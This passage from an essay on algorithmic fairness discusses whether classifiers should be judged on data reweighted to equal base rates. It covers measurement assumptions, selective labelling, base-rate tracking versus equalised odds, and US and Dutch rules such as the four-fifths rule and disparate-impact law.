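These larger numbers measure more than discrimination. The correction still continues until the callback rates are equal, but fair treatment would no longer produce equal rates once younger applicants are more likely to have a skill that employers want. Sariola and colleagues make this point about ordinary data, where they say the right callback rates are unclear. Some of the labels in this test were therefore corrected for a preference for Spanish speakers as if it were a preference for the young.

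### Matching and randomisation compared

Matching can use existing records of real people and their outcomes. Honenberger and colleagues could therefore check whether the defendants with high scores reoffended, at least as far as the police recorded it. Their comparison is only as good as the four or so features they matched on, and it can't show whether race shaped those features.

In the hiring experiment, the researchers randomly assigned ages to résumés, so other differences between applicants, recorded or not, could not explain the lower callback rates for older applicants. But the researchers still had to decide what made résumés comparable. A typical 65-year-old has a longer work history than a typical 30-year-old, and they had to choose how much of that difference to include.

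Because the applicants were invented and never started work, the experiment can establish that employers preferred younger people with similar résumés, but not who would have done the job well. So it can't test whether a classifier predicts job performance equally well for both groups, which is what equalised odds would ideally measure. The results cover one characteristic, four kinds of job and the callback stage of hiring in a single country.

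Courts are harder to study this way because researchers can't send invented defendants to be arrested and tried. The preprint describes an alternative called a vignette study, in which people judge written cases that differ only in the characteristic of interest. Judges could assess such cases with the defendant's race assigned at random. This would measure discrimination in their judgements, but they may not give a paper case the attention they would give a real defendant, and the study would provide no record of who later reoffended.

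## Whether equal base rates are the right standard

Equalising base rates can correct a sample that misrepresents the real population, but it can also produce a population that has never existed. Whether it makes sense to judge a classifier on the equalised distribution depends mainly on why the recorded base rates differ.

### Two assumptions about recorded data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the traits an institution cares about from the data it records. They call the traits the "construct space" and the data the "observed space". A college may want applicants with grit, for example, but it sees only their answers to a questionnaire that is supposed to measure grit. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so any claim that a decision is fair rests on an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe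 two:

- **"What you see is what you get":** the recorded data reflect the relevant traits accurately.
- **"We're all equal":** the groups have nearly the same distribution of relevant traits, whatever the data show.

If outcomes depend on these traits in the same way in every group, the assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about whether a base-rate gap is real. Under "what you see is what you get", the 30-point gap between A and B is real, and a distribution without it doesn't describe any real population. Under "we're all equal", the true base rates are nearly the same, and the recorded gap comes from faulty data collection.

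The assumptions also lead to different standards of fairness. Friedler and colleagues think that if the data are accurate, a fair decision maker treats people with similar data similarly. They point out that equalising outcomes would then discriminate against the group that performs better. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly, but had to select 450 people from each group, would reject 150 people in A who would repay and accept 150 in B who would not. But Friedler and colleagues also prove that if the groups are equal in the qualities the data are meant to measure, giving the groups similar decisions avoids discrimination.

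Both assumptions can be wrong at once. Friedler and colleagues note that a biased measurement can exaggerate a real difference, so a gap may be partly real and partly measurement error.

### Skewed samples

An equalised distribution is easiest to justify when the groups really have equal base rates and the sample is skewed. In Favier and colleagues' example, both groups had a true base rate of 60%, but few of group B's positives entered the data. Reweighing that sample estimates the deployment population, so the results predict how the lender will treat its actual applicants.

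The aim is to recover the true base rates, which need not be equal. If a reliable survey found true base rates of 60% in A and 50% in B, the A/B classifier would select 56% of A and 50% of B. An evaluator who assumed the same base rate for both groups would report no selection gap and miss the 6-point gap that applicants would face.

Reweighing also assumes that the people in each cell are typical of it, which is often untrue. A lender usually learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, a problem known as selective labelling. In the earlier income example, suppose that loan officers had accepted everyone in A but only people with steady incomes in B. B's recorded base rate would be 80%, although its true rate is 30%. A rule that selects everyone with a steady income would appear to have true-positive and false-positive rates of 100% in B, when the real rates are 44% and 5%. No weighting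 of the four cells can correct this, because the data contain nobody in B with an irregular income. To get the missing data, the lender would have to lend to some of the people it normally rejects.

### Biased records

Some recorded outcomes are more trustworthy than others. Bargh and colleagues consider it realistic to trust loan repayment records, but less so to trust past hiring decisions, which may contain discrimination by the employer, such as the age discrimination in the hiring experiment.

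When the records are biased, reweighing is the wrong correction because it leaves mislabelled people in the wrong cells. In the opening section's example of missed positives, an evaluator who reweighted the records would still measure a true-positive rate of 80% in B, although the real one is 65%.

If A and B really have the same base rate and biased records make them look different, the selection rates of the actual applicants are better evidence of unequal treatment than the rates on reweighted records. The A/B classifier's 18-point selection gap would then prove that at least one true error rate differs between the groups by 18 points or more. Reweighing the records would make the selection rates equal and remove this evidence. "We're all equal" therefore supports demographic parity in the deployment population, but not testing for it on reweighted records.

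The difficulty is knowing whether the groups are equal. The hiring experiment made its applicants comparable by design, but most institutions have no such evidence about the groups they assess. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African-American students. That is a reason to distrust a gap in scores, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be on a better test.

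### Past injustice that changed real outcomes

An accurately measured base-rate gap can still be unjust. Suppose that fewer people in B have steady incomes because employers discriminated against the group for decades. The records correctly show that 30% of B would repay, but in a fairer society the figure would be higher.

Friedler and colleagues offer a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups differ but an institution should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. They draw on the economist John Roemer, who argues that people disagree about when the playing field should be levelled. A college that sees itself as a social equaliser may ignore differences that arose at school, while one that wants the highest achievers at admission may take them into account.

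Reweighing data to equalise base rates generally doesn't produce the distribution that the fairer society would have, so it may not show how a classifier would perform there. If B had the same incomes as A, both groups would have a base rate of 60%, and the rule that selects people with steady incomes would select 67% of each. If we instead reweigh B's actual records to a base rate of 60%, the rule selects 29% of the reweighed group. This is because reweighing gives more weight to the people in B who repay now, most of whom have irregular incomes, and leaves everyone's income unchanged.

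Matching on income reproduces the fairer society in this example because income is the only difference between the groups. But the result is of little use to an applicant in B who is refused a loan. It shows only that the lender would have treated her equally if employers had not discriminated against people like her.

Past injustice is a better argument for changing who gets selected now, or for removing the causes of the gap, than for testing a classifier on an imaginary population. The strength of the argument depends on what the institution distributes. A place at college can improve a student's prospects, while a loan the borrower can't repay may leave her worse off.

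### Differences that nobody regards as unjust

In Kleinberg and colleagues' medical example, more women than men carry a disease. Suppose that 10% of women and 2% of men are carriers, and that a test detects 90% of carriers and wrongly flags 5% of non-carriers in both sexes. The last column shows the results after reweighing both sexes to a base rate of 6%:

| | Women | Men | Either sex, reweighted |
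|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Selection rate | 13.5% | 6.7% | 10.1% |
| Carriers among those flagged | 67% | 27% | 53% |

The figures in the reweighted column don't apply to either women or men. A doctor who relied on them would tell a man who tested positive that he had a 53% chance of being a carrier, about twice the true figure. Demographic parity among actual patients would be no better, since the doctor would have to miss more female carriers or alarm more healthy men.

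The original data are enough to show that the test satisfies equalised odds, which is what patients of either sex have reason to care about here. Using an equalised distribution to summarise the error rates would be harmless but unnecessary.

### The deployment objection

An equalised distribution differs from the population in which people are selected, unless it corrects a skewed sample. Reweighing the test data makes the A/B classifier's selection rates equal, but the same 620 people in B are still not selected. A lender that claimed demographic parity based on the reweighed data would be misleading them.

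Bargh and colleagues treat the selection gap as a form of deployment bias, which arises from the people an institution applies a model to. The gap can arise even if the model ignores group membership and has the same error rates for everyone. They therefore consider an assessment of training and testing incomplete unless it also covers the base rates of the people the model will be used on. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Zhang (2022) makes a broader criticism of pretrial risk assessment. She argues that most prominent fairness criteria equalise some form of accuracy, and that equal accuracy is not enough for equal justice.

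A defender can reply that the test is meant to measure the model, not the society around it. This is close to Kang and colleagues' reason for using base-rate-fair distributions. Suppose a company sells the A/B classifier to two lenders. One lender's applicants have a base-rate gap of 30 points, and the other's have none. The selection gap will be 18 points at the first lender and zero at the second, although the classifier has the same error rates at both. It would be odd to call the classifier unfair at the first lender and fair at the second because of this difference.

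The reply is right that different base rates can create a selection gap even when error rates are equal. But this is a defence of equalised odds, and the company could check whether equalised odds holds on the original data.

Error rates also depend on more than the model. The lender that selects everyone with a steady income applies the same rule to A and B, but its error rates differ between them because of income differences that come from society.

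The reply also applies only to the part of a selection gap that comes from a difference in base rates. That part is all 18 points in the A/B example, but it was about 3.5 of the 24 points for COMPAS.

Even where base rates account for the whole selection gap, the lender still decides whether to use the classifier, where to set the cutoff and what loan terms to offer. The company's evidence that error rates are equal is relevant to those decisions, but the lender also has to consider how the gap will affect its applicants.

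### Base-rate tracking

Instead of removing a base-rate gap, an evaluator could require the model's predictions to match it. The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed this in 2022 under the name base-rate tracking, and *Reevaluating COMPAS* describes him as claiming that it is at least a necessary condition of fairness. The idea is that a model should treat groups differently only as far as they really differ. For two groups, it requires

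average score in A − average score in B = base rate of A − base rate of B

For a yes-or-no classifier, the average score is the selection rate, so the selection gap must equal the base-rate gap. The A/B classifier fails because its selection gap is 18 points, 12 less than the base-rate gap of 30. COMPAS fails in the opposite direction at ProPublica's cutoff. Its selection gap between black and white defendants was 24 points, twice the 12-point gap in their recorded reoffending rates.

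If the base rates are equal, base-rate tracking is the same as demographic parity for a yes-or-no classifier. The A/B classifier therefore satisfies base-rate tracking on the reweighted data.

Calibration implies base-rate tracking, because a calibrated score's average in each group equals the base rate. The reverse is not true. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with base rates of two-thirds in one group and one-third in the other. If everyone in the first group scores 5/6 and everyone in the second scores 1/2, both averages are one-sixth too high, so the scores are not calibrated. They still track the base rates, because the averages differ by one-third, as the base rates do.

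Base-rate tracking guarantees little to individuals because it compares only group averages. A lender could select exactly the 600 people in A who would repay and then choose 300 people in B by lottery. The selection gap would match the base-rate gap, but 210 of the 300 people chosen from B would be expected to default.

Stewart and colleagues prove that base-rate tracking conflicts with equalised odds too. Both can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. They use the version of equalised odds that compares average scores, which is the same as Kleinberg and colleagues' two balance conditions. Let x be the average score of real negatives and y the average score of real positives. In a group with base rate p, the average score differs from the base rate by

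(1 − p)x + py − p = x − p(x + 1 − y)

Equalised odds gives both groups the same x and y. Base-rate tracking requires this difference to be the same in both groups, so subtracting one group's expression from the other's leaves

(p_A − p_B) × (x + 1 − y) = 0

If the base rates differ, x must be 0 and y must be 1, which means perfect prediction. For the A/B classifier, the left-hand side is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, the 12 points by which it fails.

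This is the same equation that Matsui Smola and Smola derived, and it requires only that each group's average score match its base rate. Stewart and colleagues' theorem has a weaker condition, which allows the averages to differ from the base rates as long as the difference is the same in every group.

Under equalised odds, the selection gap equals the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR), by the selection-gap identity. When base rates differ, demographic parity therefore requires TPR − FPR to be 0, as in a lottery, and base-rate tracking requires it to be 1, as in perfect prediction. A useful but imperfect classifier has a value between 0 and 1, so if it satisfies equalised odds, it fails both other criteria.

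Eva also suggested comparing ratios instead of differences, so that the average score divided by the base rate is the same in each group. Stewart and colleagues state, without giving a proof, that this version conflicts with equalised odds, with the same two exceptions. Their claim is slightly too strong. Suppose a classifier selects half of the real positives in A and B and none of the real negatives. It selects 30% of A and 15% of B, which is half of the base rate in each group. The ratios match and equalised odds holds, although the base rates differ and the classifier misses half of the positives. The exceptions should therefore include any score that gives every real negative a 0. Few real classifiers avoid false positives entirely, so the conflict remains in practice.

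Nielsen and Stewart proposed spanning partly in response to these results. Spanning requires only that a group's base rate lie within the range of its scores. It is compatible with equalised odds, but nearly every yes-or-no classifier satisfies it at any base rates, so it can't help an evaluator choose between the deployment population and one with equalised base rates.

Base-rate tracking is not neutral in that choice, since it treats the actual base-rate gap as a legitimate reason for predictions to differ. This seems right for the disease test. It is much harder to accept where biased records created the gap, because a model could then satisfy the criterion by reproducing the bias. Cases where past injustice caused the gap are harder to judge, since the gap is a real difference in repayment and also a result of wrongdoing.

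### Legal rules based on actual selection rates

The four-fifths rule in US employment law is based on the selection rates of actual applicants. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to the National Law Review, the Guidelines define a selection procedure broadly enough to include AI screening tools.

Suppose an employer uses the A/B classifier to screen applicants. B's selection rate is 68% of A's, which is below the four-fifths threshold. On reweighted data the ratio would be 100%, but the employer can't comply by reporting that figure, because the rule applies to the people actually screened. With the same error rates and a base rate of 60% in A, B would need a base rate of a little over 41% for the classifier to pass.

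Failing the four-fifths rule doesn't by itself make a screening tool unlawful. A claim of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, has three steps under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
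3. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Even a perfect classifier would fail the four-fifths rule for A and B, but the employer would have a strong defence at the second step. The law can therefore accept a selection gap that demographic parity would forbid. For Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, the essential question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. She is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

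Error rates could help answer that question if the recorded outcome fairly measures job performance. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The groups' different rates of finishing school did not excuse the company, because the relevant outcome was job performance.

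The US government is now trying to narrow these rules. In June 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It gives the example of the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, which could be sued for using a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better, but would discriminate by race if it threw out the results.

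The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that selection procedures are job-related, and would require plaintiffs to prove that the practice itself, not external factors, caused the disparity. An employer might then argue that a base-rate gap is an external factor, and offer results on an equalised distribution as evidence that its classifier did not cause the disparity. It is unclear whether a court would accept this, since the gap in schooling in *Griggs* also came from outside the company.

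The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Guidelines. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported a projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. No final rescission seems to have appeared by early December. Rescission would not repeal the three-step test, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991.

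The four-fifths rule also applies the same threshold whatever the size of the groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises fixed thresholds because they raise false alarms in small groups and can miss real disparities in large ones. If an employer selected applicants by fair coin toss, with 20 applicants in each of two groups, one group's selection rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's about 46% of the time. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that account for group size.

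### Examining base rates before relying on demographic parity

Some European guidance relies on selection rates as well. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends demographic parity for assessing algorithms that choose people for closer investigation, but its framework doesn't explicitly mention error rates. Dutch researchers have used an equivalent measure to study checks on students' eligibility for government grants. Demographic parity is convenient in such cases because an agency may know the true outcome only for the people it investigated.

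Bargh and colleagues, who work at a research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, advise institutions to examine base rates before enforcing demographic parity or drawing conclusions from it, because selection rates alone don't show whether error rates are equal. In their view, if base rates differ and an institution must satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds, it can only address the social causes of the base-rate gap or select people at random.

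The advice is sound but hard to follow when an agency doesn't know the outcomes, because it then doesn't know the base rates either. This is also when demographic parity is most convenient, since it can be measured without outcomes. Bargh and colleagues suggest that researchers at least estimate whether a gap in base rates is likely. Past investigations are a poor guide if the agency investigated some groups more readily than others. Investigating a random sample of people from each group would give a better estimate and would also let the agency measure its algorithm's error rates.
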